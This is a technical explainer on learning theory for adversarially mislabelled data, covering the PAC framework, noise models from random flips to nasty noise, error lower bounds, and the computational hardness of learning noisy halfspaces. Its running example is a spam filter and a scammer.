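# Learning from adversarially mislabelled data: what boosting and support vector machine theory guarantees

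## What kinds of wrong label does learning theory distinguish?

A classifier is a rule that sorts objects into classes, such as emails into spam and genuine mail. A learning algorithm builds this rule from training examples, which are objects labelled with their class. Some of the labels are usually wrong. Annotators make mistakes, and an attacker may plant errors if the classifier protects something valuable. The theory of learning with label noise studies what accuracy an algorithm can still guarantee when some of its training labels are wrong.

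The guarantee depends at least as much on how the errors arise as on how many there are. Fifty wrong labels in a thousand do limited damage if they fall at random, but someone who knows the algorithm can place the same fifty where they do the most damage. Theorists therefore define several noise models, each specifying exactly how the data may be corrupted before the algorithm receives them, and a theorem that holds under one model can fail under another.

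### Learning from random examples

Nearly all of this work uses the framework of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown target rule c, from a class C that the learner knows, gives every object x its true label c(x), either +1 or −1. An unknown probability distribution D produces the objects. The learner receives n independent draws from D with their true labels and outputs a rule h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) for a fresh draw x from D. An algorithm PAC-learns C if, for every target in C and every distribution D, its output has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for example, about 99 training runs in 100 must produce a rule that misclassifies at most 5% of new objects.

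Some algorithms do this only for one particular distribution, such as the uniform one. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call this fixed-distribution learning, in contrast to the distribution-independent learning of the original definition. They call an algorithm efficient if the number of examples and the running time both grow at most polynomially with the dimension of the data.

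The class that matters most here is the class of halfspaces, also called linear classifiers or linear threshold functions. Describe each email by a vector x of numbers, such as word counts. A halfspace has a weight vector w and answers +1 when the inner product w·x is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. Geometrically, the points where w·x = 0 form a hyperplane, and the answer depends only on which side of it x lies. (A constant extra coordinate in x allows for hyperplanes that miss the origin.)

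How hard a halfspace is to learn depends on its margin γ, the smallest distance between any clean example and the true separating hyperplane after all examples are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1. A margin of 0.1 means that every clean email is at least 0.1 from the boundary, so a learner can tilt the hyperplane slightly without misclassifying any of them. If w has length 1, the distance for an example x with label y is y(w·x). *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) also uses "margin" for a single example and a real-valued rule f, to mean y f(x), the amount by which f gets that example right.

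### Boosting and the support vector machine

Boosting combines inaccurate classifiers into an accurate one. It uses a weak learner, which is an algorithm that takes training examples with weights that add up to 1 and returns a rule whose weighted error is at most 1/2 − a, where a is the learner's advantage over guessing. A boosting algorithm runs the weak learner many times. After each round, it shifts weight towards the examples that the rules so far have handled badly, and at the end it combines the rules by vote. For example, suppose three rules each misjudge three of nine emails, and no two rules misjudge the same email. Each rule is wrong on a third of the emails, but the majority vote is right on all nine. An email with a wrong label looks like a persistent failure, so boosting keeps giving it more weight. Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, therefore limits the weight on any single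 example.

The support vector machine (SVM) looks for a halfspace directly. Finding the w that makes the fewest mistakes is computationally hard in general, so the SVM instead minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), averaged over the training examples. A spam email (y = +1) with w·x = 1.2 has a loss of 0, one with w·x = 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 although w classifies it correctly, and one with w·x = −2 has a loss of 3. The hinge loss is called a convex surrogate because its convexity makes the minimum easy to find and it can stand in for the number of mistakes, since every mistake has a loss of at least 1.

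The SVM also restricts the length of w, either by a fixed bound W or, in the usual textbook form, by a penalty that grows with the length. When the clean data have margin γ, the bound W = 1/γ is large enough to allow zero hinge loss on them. If w is the unit vector perpendicular to the true hyperplane, scaled to length 1/γ, then y w·x is at least 1 on every clean example. The bound also limits the loss from a wrong label. Since all points lie in the unit ball, w·x never exceeds W in size, so the hinge loss on one example is at most 1 + W. With γ = 0.1 this limit is 11, so a single badly placed false label can add as much loss as eleven mistakes right at the boundary.

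### From coin tosses to an adversary

Valiant dropped the assumption of correct data within a year of defining PAC learning, when he introduced the malicious noise model in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985). Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed a far milder model in 1988. In the same year, Kearns and Li studied malicious noise in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a conference paper whose journal version followed in 1993. They report Valiant's suspicion that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates" and give a formal version of it.

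Robert Sloan compared the variants in 1988 and again in *Four types of noise in data for PAC learning* (1995). The 1988 paper also covered attribute noise, in which errors affect the object's description but not its label. In *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning*, Sloan (1992) withdrew that paper's efficient algorithm for malicious attribute noise and said it was an open question whether any such algorithm exists.

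The six models below are ordered roughly from the weakest source of error to the strongest. In the example used for all of them, a company trains a spam filter on 1,000 emails, 400 spam and 600 genuine. The noise rate η, the fraction of examples that is or may be corrupted, is 5%. Forty of the spam emails belong to one rare invoice scam, which a scammer wants the filter to let through.

**Random classification noise**, Angluin and Laird's model, flips each email's label independently, here with probability 5%, and leaves the emails themselves unchanged. On average 50 labels flip, give or take about 7, and only 2 of them are on the invoice scam. Blanc and colleagues class this noise as "benign" because the process treats all examples alike.

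**Sloppy labels.** In *Learning SVMs from Sloppily Labeled Data*, Stempfel and Ralaivola (2009) let the chance of a flip depend only on the true class, a model also called class-conditional noise. Their motivating case is learning from positive and unlabelled data. Suppose the company labels every email that users reported as spam and every other email as genuine. If users fail to report one spam email in eight and never report a genuine one, about 50 of the 400 spam emails are labelled genuine, and all 600 genuine emails are labelled correctly. The overall error rate is again 5%, but all the errors are spam labelled as genuine, and about 5 of them fall on the scam.

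Under **Massart noise**, an adversary chooses a separate flip probability for each point, anywhere from zero up to a cap below one half, and the labels are then flipped at random with those probabilities. With a cap of 5%, the adversary can only reduce the noise on some emails, but this deprives the learner of a constant rate that it could correct for. With a cap of 40%, the adversary could set a 40% flip probability on 125 chosen emails, including the 40 scam emails, and zero on the rest. This again flips 50 labels on average, now including 16 on scam emails. The correct label is still the more likely one for every email.

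**Adversarial label noise.** Here the cap is gone, and the adversary may flip the labels of any 5% of the emails with certainty. The scammer flips the labels of all 40 scam emails and has 10 flips left, so the training set contains no evidence that the scam is spam. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) separates two versions by what the adversary knows. Under nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the sample before choosing which labels to flip. Under agnostic noise, the adversary must commit beforehand to a false labelling rule f that differs from the target on at most an η share of the distribution, and the learner receives random examples labelled by f. Blanc cites a recent proof that the two versions are equivalent up to polynomial factors in sample size and running time, so seeing the sample gives the adversary little extra power.

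**Malicious noise.** In Valiant's model, a coin toss decides whether the adversary controls each of the 1,000 positions. At a controlled position, the adversary may put any email with any label, including emails that would never occur in reality. Kearns and Li assume that the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target, the distribution, the noise rate and the learning algorithm's current internal state. The adversary cannot foresee later coin tosses or later examples. Blanc and colleagues also define strong malicious noise, where the adversary sees the entire sample and all the coin tosses before placing any emails.

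In both versions, the adversary cannot choose which clean emails disappear. Chance removes about 2 of the 40 scam emails, and the other 38 or so stay in the data with the correct label. The scammer can still outnumber them, for instance by adding 50 copies of the scam marked "genuine". Blanc and colleagues describe malicious noise as additive because the adversary can add false data but cannot choose what to remove.

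**Nasty noise.** In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) let the adversary choose which emails to replace after seeing all 1,000 clean ones. The adversary also knows the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm, and can substitute any emails and labels. The scammer can delete all 40 scam emails and 10 others, and write 50 forgeries in their place. The only restriction is that the number of replacements must follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. Blanc and colleagues point out that, within this restriction, the adversary can still make more replacements in the samples where they do most harm. Kearns and Li had earlier remarked that one could let the adversary modify a fixed fraction of the sample in any way, and thought this a realistic model of "error bursts" in faulty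 transmission equipment.

| Noise model | Who picks the corrupted examples | Can the points change? | What the adversary knows | The 40 scam emails, at a 5% noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance, at one rate for all | No | No adversary | About 2 carry a false label |
| Sloppy labels | Chance, at one rate per class | No | No adversary | About 5 carry a false label |
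| Massart noise | Chance, at rates the adversary sets point by point | No | Target, distribution and algorithm, but not the coin tosses | About 16 carry a false label (with a 40% cap) |
| Adversarial label noise | The adversary | No | The whole sample, or only the distribution in the agnostic version | All 40 carry a false label |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Yes | Target, distribution, the algorithm's state and the examples so far | About 38 survive intact, against some 50 forgeries |
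| Nasty noise | The adversary | Yes | Target, distribution, algorithm and the whole sample | None survives, and some 50 forgeries stand in for them and 10 other emails |

These kinds of noise are only partly ordered by generality. Random classification noise is a special case of sloppy labels, with equal rates for the two classes, and sloppy labels are a special case of Massart noise as long as both rates stay under the cap. An adversary who may flip any 5% of labels can imitate all of these at an overall rate of 5%. Neither adversarial label noise nor malicious noise includes the other, though nasty noise includes both. Only the malicious adversary can invent emails, and only the label adversary can mislabel every example of the scam. Chance decides which examples the malicious adversary can replace, and it leaves 38 correct examples of the scam in place.

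### Error on clean data and error on noisy data

In all six models, as in standard PAC learning, the learner must find a rule with low clean error, which is the probability that the rule disagrees with the true target on a fresh, uncorrupted draw from D. Kearns and Li stress that they do not ask an algorithm to "fit the noise", meaning to predict the output of the corrupted source. A company wants its spam filter to stop spam, so each of the scammer's false labels that the filter reproduces is a mistake. Under malicious and nasty noise, the forgeries may even be emails that never occur under D, and matching their labels does not lower the clean error.

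Kearns and Li draw positive and negative examples from separate distributions and require an error below ε on each, which is slightly stricter than requiring a low average error. At ε = 5%, a filter in the example would have to miss fewer than 20 of the 400 spam emails and block fewer than 30 of the 600 genuine ones, so it could not make up for many errors on the smaller class by making few on the larger one.

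The learner never observes the clean error. It can only count disagreements with the labels it has. Suppose a filter disagrees with 80 of the 1,000 training labels, a noisy error of 8%. Ignoring sampling fluctuations, how many emails does it actually misjudge?

Under random classification noise there is an exact answer. A filter with clean error e disagrees with a label in two situations: the filter is wrong and the label intact, with probability e(1 − η), or the filter is right and the label flipped, with probability (1 − e)η. The sum gives

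noisy error = η + (1 − 2η) · e.

With η = 0.05 and a noisy error of 0.08, the clean error e is 0.03/0.9, or 3.3%. Noisy error rises with e, so the filter with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error, and the learner can rank filters by how well they agree with the noisy labels.

Even sloppy labels change how filters rank. Suppose one filter's only errors are 40 missed spam emails, and another's are 40 blocked genuine emails. Both have a clean error of 4%, and under random classification noise both would disagree with 86 labels. In the user reports described above, one spam email in eight is labelled "genuine". The filter that misses spam agrees with 5 of those false labels, so it disagrees with 35 labels on the spam it misses and 45 on the spam it catches, 80 in all. The filter that blocks genuine mail disagrees with all 50 false labels and 40 true ones, 90 in all. Training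 on such data therefore favours filters that let spam through, and a learner has to correct for that.

The true rule still has fewer disagreements than either, with 50. It also has the fewest expected disagreements under Massart noise, because departing from the true label increases the expected number wherever the chance of a flip is below one half. Given enough data and unlimited computing time, a learner could therefore find the target by minimising disagreements under any of the three models that flip labels at random.

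If an adversary chooses the false labels, we can only determine a range for the filter's true error. If all 50 false labels are among the filter's 80 disagreements, the filter misjudges 30 emails. If the filter agrees with every false label, it misjudges those 50 emails as well as the 80, for a total of 130. In general, clean error and noisy error differ by at most η, so the clean error here is 8% plus or minus 5 percentage points. Nasty noise gives the same range, because the adversary may have removed 50 emails that the filter would have got wrong.

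Malicious noise allows a tighter bound on clean error. About 950 of the emails are a fair random sample with true labels, and the filter disagrees with at most 80 of those labels, so its clean error is at most 80/950, or 8.4%. In symbols, clean error is at most the noisy error divided by 1 − η. The bound rises to 13% when the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt.

In agnostic learning, a separate line of work, the learner tries to predict the noisy labels themselves. It does not assume that any rule in C is correct, and it looks for a rule whose noisy error is within a small excess of the lowest noisy error of any rule in C. This goal is sensible when no true rule exists, as when doctors disagree about a diagnosis. A guarantee on noisy error also limits clean error, but less tightly. If an adversary has falsified 5% of the labels, the true target has a noisy error of 5%, so an agnostic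 learner with an excess of one percentage point returns a rule with a noisy error of at most 6%. That rule's clean error can be as high as 11%.

The best kind of rule also depends on how error is measured. Blanc notes that when rules are scored against the corrupted labels, picking the member of C with the fewest training mistakes achieves the optimal error of about η. When they are scored against the true target, no deterministic rule can guarantee the optimal error, so the learner has to output a rule that answers partly at random.

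## How much adversarial noise can any learner tolerate?

If an adversary controls part of the data, there is a limit to the accuracy a learner can guarantee, even with unlimited data and computing time. Kearns and Li proved that, under malicious noise, a learner can guarantee an error below ε on clean data only if the noise rate η is below ε/(1 + ε). The noise rate must therefore be lower than the error rate the user will accept. For a 10% error, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

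### Two targets that produce the same data

The proof uses only two candidate targets. Suppose that copies of one invoice email make up a fraction ε of all mail. The candidates are a strict filter, which marks the invoice as spam, and a lenient filter, which marks it as genuine. They agree on every other email. The adversary fills every position it controls in the training set with a copy of the invoice that has the wrong label.

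If the strict filter is the target, a training example is an invoice correctly labelled "spam" with probability (1 − η)ε, an invoice falsely labelled "genuine" with probability η, and some other email with its true label the rest of the time. If the lenient filter is the target, "spam" becomes the false label, so the two invoice probabilities swap and everything else stays the same. The two cases produce identical data when the invoice probabilities are equal:

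η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.1 and 1,100 training emails, on average the adversary controls 100 emails and the other 1,000 are clean, made up of 100 invoices and 900 other emails. The learner therefore receives 100 invoices marked "spam", 100 marked "genuine" and 900 undisputed emails, whichever filter is the target.

The data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm is equally likely to produce any given filter in either. That filter must call the invoice either spam or genuine, so it has a clean error of ε in one of the two cases. Kearns and Li require an error below ε, so this counts as failure. The algorithm therefore fails with probability one half or more in at least one case. More data does not help, because the invoice labels are still split evenly. A noise rate above the limit does not help the learner either, because the adversary can use some of its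 turns to insert honest examples. At a rate of 20%, it would do so on about 55% of its turns.

Kearns and Li's own proof is slightly longer because their learner can ask for a positive or a negative example. The adversary must disguise both sources, which takes four points: one that both rules accept, one that neither accepts, and one that each rule accepts alone. It inserts the point that only the false rule accepts when the learner asks for a positive example, and the point that only the true rule accepts when the learner asks for a negative one. The balance equation is the same as before. Any two halfspaces whose boundaries cross provide four such points, one in each of the regions the boundaries form.

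The limit is much lower for a learner that sees only one class. Kearns and Li showed this for conjunctions, which are rules that accept an object only if it meets every condition on a list. A learner of conjunctions over n yes-or-no features that sees only positive examples can succeed only if the noise rate is below ε/(n − 1), or about 0.5% for 20 features and ε = 0.1. There are many candidate targets, each of which rejects a different rare object. The adversary inserts the object that the true target rejects, exactly as often as each of the other rare objects occurs naturally, so without negative examples the learner cannot tell which object was inserted.

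### The lowest error at a given noise rate

Solving the noise limit η = ε/(1 + ε) for ε shows that, at malicious noise rate η, no learner that outputs a deterministic rule can guarantee a clean error below η/(1 − η). This lower bound is 5.3% at a noise rate of 5% and 11.1% at a rate of 10%. At a rate of one third, it reaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Under nasty noise, no learner can guarantee an error below 2η, as Bshouty and colleagues proved when they introduced the model. Suppose two possible targets differ only on the invoice, which makes up a fraction 2η of the mail, and the adversary flips the label of each copy with probability ½. In a sample of 1,000 emails with η = 5%, about 100 are invoices and about 50 of those receive a false label. The invoice labels are then fair coin tosses under either target, so any deterministic filter has an error of at least 10% under one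 of them. The adversary corrupts each example with probability 2η × ½ = η, so the total number of corruptions follows the binomial distribution that the model requires.

This adversary changes only labels, so the 2η floor applies to adversarial label noise too. The malicious adversary does less damage with the same 50 corruptions because it cannot remove correct copies of the invoice. Its 50 forgeries can balance only 50 correct copies among the 950 clean emails. Each flipped label replaces a correct copy with a false one, so 50 flips are enough to balance an invoice that occurs 100 times.

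### Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements

A learner can come arbitrarily close to both floors by outputting the rule in C that disagrees with the fewest training labels. If 50 of 1,000 training emails are corrupt, the true target can disagree only with those 50, so the chosen rule h disagrees with at most 50 labels.

The bounds that relate clean error to noisy error limit how many emails h misjudges. Under malicious noise, h misjudges at most 50 of the 950 clean emails, a rate of η/(1 − η), or 5.3%. Under nasty noise, it misjudges at most 100 of the 1,000 original emails, a rate of 2η, or 10%. In both cases, the emails counted are a random sample of mail.

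It remains to show that h's error on a fair sample is close to its error on fresh data. The learner picked h after seeing the sample, and a rule from a rich enough class could fit the sample by luck. The VC dimension d measures this richness. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in C can label in every possible way. For halfspaces through the origin, d equals the number of coordinates. If d is finite, the rules in C can label a large sample in relatively few distinct ways, so it is unlikely that any of them has a much lower error on the sample than on fresh data. Some constant multiple of (d + log(1/δ))/t² examples is enough for every rule's sample error to be within t of its true error, with probability 1 − δ. The final error is then at most η/(1 − η) or 2η, plus a small multiple of t.

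With d = 100 and t = 1%, d/t² is a million examples. If we allow an error of, say, 1.1 times the floor plus t, a learner needs only about d/t examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

For a finite class, Kearns and Li gave a direct argument that does not need the VC dimension. Suppose that η is below ε/4, and accept any rule that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of the sample. A rule with a clean error of ε or more disagrees with each example with probability at least 3ε/4, even if the adversary always supports it. The chance that such a rule passes the test on m examples is at most e^(−mε/24). Adding up this chance over all rules in the class, and requiring the total to be at most δ/2, gives

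m = (24/ε)(ln |C| + ln(2/δ)).

If 100 bits are enough to describe any rule in the class, the class has at most 2¹⁰⁰ members. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 18,000 examples of each class, at noise rates up to 2.5%.

Learning needs much more data as the noise rate approaches the limit of ε/(1 + ε). Let Δ be the gap between the noise rate and this limit. *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) proved that any learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10, this expression is 2,000 when Δ = 0.01 and 110,000 when Δ = 0.001.

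Blanc and colleagues point out that a class is learnable without noise exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Every such class is therefore also learnable to an error proportional to η under malicious or nasty noise, if computing time is unlimited. But finding the best rule may take exponential time, and Servedio noted in 2003 that the best efficient algorithms known for halfspaces tolerated far less malicious noise than the theoretical limit.

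### Why it matters who picks the false labels

Massart noise has no such floor, even though an adversary sets the flip probabilities. The true target has the fewest expected disagreements, and the cap b limits how small its lead over any other rule h can be. At a point x where h differs from the target, the label contradicts h with probability 1 − η(x) and the target with probability η(x), where η(x) is the flip probability. The difference is at least 1 − 2b. Averaging over all points gives

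noisy error of h − noisy error of the target ≥ (1 − 2b) × clean error of h.

A rule with a substantial clean error therefore has a measurably higher noisy error than the target, and enough data will reveal the difference. With a cap of 40%, for example, a filter with a clean error of 5% has a noisy error at least one percentage point above the target's. In the worst case, the filter disagrees with an average of 10 more labels than the target does among 1,000 emails, with a standard deviation of about 7, so it could match the labels better than the target by chance. Among 100,000 emails, the average difference is 1,000 labels, with a standard deviation of about 70. For any cap b below one half, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/((1 − 2b)ε)² examples are enough to bring the clean error below any chosen ε.

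So a learner with unlimited computing time can find the target when 40% of labels are flipped at random, but it cannot guarantee an error below 10% when an adversary chooses 5% of labels to flip. The Massart adversary can bring the labels at each point no closer to an even split than 60 to 40. The adversary who chooses which labels to flip can use all of its flips on the invoice, which is enough to split that email's labels evenly if it makes up 10% of the data.

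### Rules that answer partly at random

The proofs of the η/(1 − η) and 2η floors assume that the filter always gives the invoice the same answer. A filter that tosses a coin for every invoice is wrong half the time whichever target is true, so its expected error is half of the floor. This benefit is difficult to get in general, when the learner does not know which examples are in dispute.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that even randomised rules cannot guarantee an error below ½ · η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. They could approach this bound only with a sample larger than the number of possible objects. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension d, they reached 6/7 of the lowest error that deterministic rules can guarantee. In 2026, Blanc gave a learner that comes within any t > 0 of the optimal error using about d/t² examples.

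Blanc's learner cannot identify the clean examples, so it searches for a randomised rule that does well on every set of (1 − η)n training examples that some rule in C labels perfectly. The clean examples form one of these sets, so the randomised rule does well on them. Blanc proves that such a rule exists using the minimax theorem from game theory, which reduces the problem to finding a good answer for any given probability distribution over possible targets. The final classifier draws rules at random from a weighted mixture of rules in C. With probability 16/19 it takes the majority vote of seven draws, and otherwise it follows a single draw.

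Blanc also determined the optimum for the other adversarial models. Each value in the table is achievable up to an arbitrarily small excess.

| Noise model | Lowest guaranteed error, deterministic rules | Lowest guaranteed error, randomised rules | Both at η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 10% and 7.5% |
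| Nasty noise, distribution known | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |
| Adversarial label noise | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |

The value 3η/2 comes from an adversary that makes one common email look rare and gives another contradictory labels. Suppose that an invoice and a newsletter each make up 5% of the mail, and that thousands of rare emails make up the rest. The adversary replaces nearly all copies of the newsletter with falsely labelled invoices, and gives the few remaining copies a false label, so that the newsletter looks like any other rare email. Invoices now make up 10% of the data, half with each label, so the learner can only guess their label at random, which adds 2.5% to its clean error. The learner also gets the newsletter wrong, since nothing distinguishes it from the correctly labelled rare emails, and this adds another 5%. A learner that knows the distribution can defend against this, because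 it can detect that an email which should make up 5% of the sample has almost vanished.

### What the lower bounds assume

All these lower bounds on error for deterministic rules depend on a single object that makes up a sizeable share of the data, a case that any distribution-independent learner must handle. Knowing the distribution does not help a deterministic learner in the invoice examples, because the distribution is the same under both targets. If no object has much weight, Blanc shows that a randomised rule can be made deterministic with almost no increase in error, by making its random choice once in advance for each possible object. This works because the errors average out over many objects.

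A spread-out distribution lowers the minimum error that adversarial label noise can force, but not to zero. For example, if the data come from a standard Gaussian, two halfspaces through the origin whose boundaries meet at an angle of 18 degrees disagree on 10% of the data. An adversary with η = 5% can make the labels in that region fair coin tosses. A halfspace midway between the two has an error of only 5%, whichever is the target. No rule can guarantee a lower error, because any prediction in the region where they disagree is wrong for one of the two targets, so the two errors add up to at least 10%.

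The lower bounds do not assume a margin, but adding that assumption alone does not rule them out. Suppose the invoice is at (1, 0), all other mail is at (0, 1), and "spam" is the positive class. The weight vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 both label the other mail as spam but disagree about the invoice. Both hyperplanes are about 0.71 from each point, which is a very large margin, yet the adversary's strategy works exactly as before.

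A margin helps when the clean data are also spread out. Suppose the clean points densely fill two round patches on opposite sides of the origin, with a wide empty band between them, and the adversary can change only labels. Any hyperplane through the origin that disagrees with the target on 10% of the data must cut through the patches, so it passes too close to some points to have the assumed margin. The learner can rule it out from the positions of the points alone. This leaves only the target and its exact opposite, and the learner can use the training labels to choose between them at any noise rate below one half.

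## Why do efficient algorithms tolerate less than the theoretical limit?

A learner can come close to the theoretical limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. For halfspaces, nobody knows an efficient way to find this rule when some labels are wrong, and complexity theorists have strong evidence that none exists.

Without noise, learning a halfspace is easy. Each training example gives an inequality, y(w·x) > 0, and linear programming finds weights w that satisfy them all in polynomial time. If 50 of 1,000 labels are false, the learner must also work out which inequalities to drop, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to pick 50 examples out of 1,000. It could instead try every way a halfspace can split the sample, but the number of splits grows roughly like 1,000^d in d dimensions. Trying them all is feasible in two dimensions, but not for a spam filter that counts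 a hundred different words.

### When the learner must output a halfspace

Daniely (2015) notes in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* that Richard Karp's early paper on NP-hard problems already covered this problem. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

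Kearns and Li proved that finding a rule with nearly the fewest disagreements is equivalent, up to constant factors, to tolerating malicious noise. If an efficient algorithm always finds a rule in C with at most r times the fewest possible disagreements, it can learn C at a noise rate of ε/(8r). At that rate, the target has few enough disagreements that a rule with r times as many is still guaranteed to have an error below ε on clean data.

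Conversely, suppose an efficient learner outputs rules in C and tolerates a noise rate of ε/r. Then, for any fixed set of labelled points, we can use it to find a rule in C that disagrees with at most 2r times as many labels as the best rule in C does. We feed the learner random draws from the set and treat the points that the best rule gets wrong as the adversary's forgeries. Any proof that this approximation is hard therefore also limits the noise that such a learner can tolerate.

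Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) proved in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* that even a very crude approximation is hard. For any constant t > 0, however small, no efficient algorithm can always find a halfspace that is right on a fraction ½ + t of the examples, even when some halfspace is right on a fraction 1 − t, unless P = NP. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra independently proved the same, even for points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The result is as strong as possible because any halfspace or its reverse is right on at least half of the examples.

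In their proof, Feldman and colleagues construct systems of linear equations for which it is hard to tell whether some candidate solution satisfies nearly all the equations or every candidate misses nearly all of them by a clear amount. We can turn each equation a·z = b into two inequalities, a·z > b − s and a·z < b + s for a small s, and each inequality into a labelled example. A candidate that solves the equation satisfies both inequalities, while one that misses it by more than s satisfies exactly one. A nearly solvable system therefore gives examples that some halfspace labels almost perfectly, while for the other systems no halfspace labels much more than half the examples correctly.

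Later work ruled out some ways around this result. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proved that finding a halfspace remains NP-hard even when a conjunction fits nearly all the data. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extended the hardness result to learners that output the sign of a polynomial of any fixed degree. These theorems leave open whether a learner could succeed with another kind of rule, such as a large neural network.

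### When the learner may output any rule

Hardness is more difficult to prove when the learner may output any kind of rule, because a good rule that isn't a halfspace may not reveal a good halfspace. Feldman and colleagues proved it only for noise rates very close to one half, assuming that a particular cryptosystem is secure. Other early results ruled out only efficient learners that match the best halfspace exactly. Daniely observed that these results did not rule out an efficient learner with 1.001 times the lowest possible error.

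Daniely ruled out far weaker guarantees, using an assumption about a puzzle called K-XOR. The puzzle has n yes-or-no variables, and each constraint fixes whether the number of "yes" values among K of them must be odd or even. If we draw a long list of constraints at random, even the best assignment satisfies only about half of them. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a list from one in which some assignment satisfies all but a small constant fraction of the constraints. Those unsatisfied constraints make the puzzle hard, because Gaussian elimination quickly finds an assignment that satisfies every constraint when one exists.

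A constraint can serve as a labelled example, with the variables it names giving the point and "odd" or "even" giving the label. In a random list, the labels are random too, so no rule can predict them. Daniely's construction turns a nearly satisfiable list into examples that some halfspace labels almost perfectly. If an efficient learner could beat guessing on these examples, we could detect that a list was not random by running the learner on it and checking whether its rule predicts the labels.

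The list must be much longer than the description of the rule, because otherwise the rule could store the labels. Suppose the description takes 1,000 bits and the list has 100,000 constraints. The probability that any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules agrees with 60% of the coin tosses is then below e^(−1,300). This is why Daniely assumes that the puzzle stays hard even with a very large number of constraints.

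Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error noticeably below one half, even if some halfspace is wrong on only 1% of the labels. This error is measured on the noisy labels, but the error on clean labels differs from it by at most the noise rate, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a clean error much below 49% either. The K-XOR assumption is unproven, though Daniely shows that it holds for several large families of algorithms. He also proves a version of the theorem without any assumption for statistical query algorithms, which use averages over the data, given to limited precision, instead of individual examples. Most known learning algorithms have a version that works this way.

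Learning remains hard even with a margin if the margin may shrink as the dimension n grows, because Daniely's theorem still holds for some margins of 1/n^c, where c is a constant. Algorithms exist for a fixed margin γ, but Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, report that the best ones for adversarial labels have running times that grow exponentially as the margin shrinks, as the required accuracy rises, or both. A factor of e^(1/γ), for example, is about 22,000 at γ = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.01.

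The way we measure the margin also matters. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) considers points whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1, with a margin of 0.5 on that scale. It proves that no efficient learner can output a halfspace that keeps the full margin and has an error within a constant factor of the best, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

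All these theorems concern the worst distribution for the learner. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) takes them as a reason to look for conditions on the data that make learning feasible. Some familiar distributions help, but *Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space* (Klivans and Kothari, 2014) gives evidence that matching the best halfspace's error to within any ε takes more than polynomial time even on Gaussian data.

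### Rerunning a noise-free learner until a sample is clean

Efficient learners can cope with noise rates that fall as the dimension grows. Kearns and Li gave a conversion that works for any class with an efficient noise-free learner. If that learner needs m examples, the conversion runs it on enough fresh samples of size m that at least one is probably free of corruption. There is no way to know which sample that was, so the conversion tests all the resulting rules on further noisy examples and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements.

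Running a noise-free learner repeatedly on fresh samples of m examples tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m. For m = 100, with natural logarithms, this expression equals 4.6%. At that noise rate, a sample of 100 is clean with probability 0.954¹⁰⁰, or about 0.9%. Kearns and Li require the noise-free learner to succeed only half the time, so each run has at least a 0.45% chance of producing a good rule. After about 1,270 runs, which use 127,000 examples, the chance that no run has produced a good rule is about 1 in 300.

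Suppose a good rule has a clean error of at most 5%. Even if every forgery in the test data contradicts it, this rule disagrees with only about 9.4% of the test labels, and the winning rule disagrees with no more than that. About 95.4% of the test examples are clean, so the winner's clean error is at most 9.4/95.4, or 9.8%, ignoring sampling fluctuations. The noise has roughly doubled the error the learner can guarantee.

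At a noise rate of (ln m)/m, a sample of m examples is clean with probability about 1/m, so the number of runs needed to draw a clean sample is polynomial in m. At a fixed noise rate, that number grows exponentially with m. With m = 100 and 20% noise, only about one sample in five billion is clean.

Even without noise, a learner needs at least on the order of d/ε examples for a class of VC dimension d, so the conversion can tolerate a noise rate of at most about (ε/d) ln(d/ε). Ignoring constant factors, this is 0.7% for d = 100 and ε = 0.1, far below the theoretical limit of ε/(1 + ε), which is 9.1%. Daniely reported that the best algorithms known in 2015 for halfspaces under arbitrary distributions beat guessing only at noise rates up to about (log n)/n in n dimensions, the same order of magnitude as the conversion's maximum rate.

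When a margin separates the classes, the tolerable noise rate need not fall as the dimension grows. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, gives an algorithm that tolerates a rate of order εγ√log(1/γ), or about 1.5% at ε = γ = 0.1, again ignoring constants.

### Massart noise lies between random and adversarial noise

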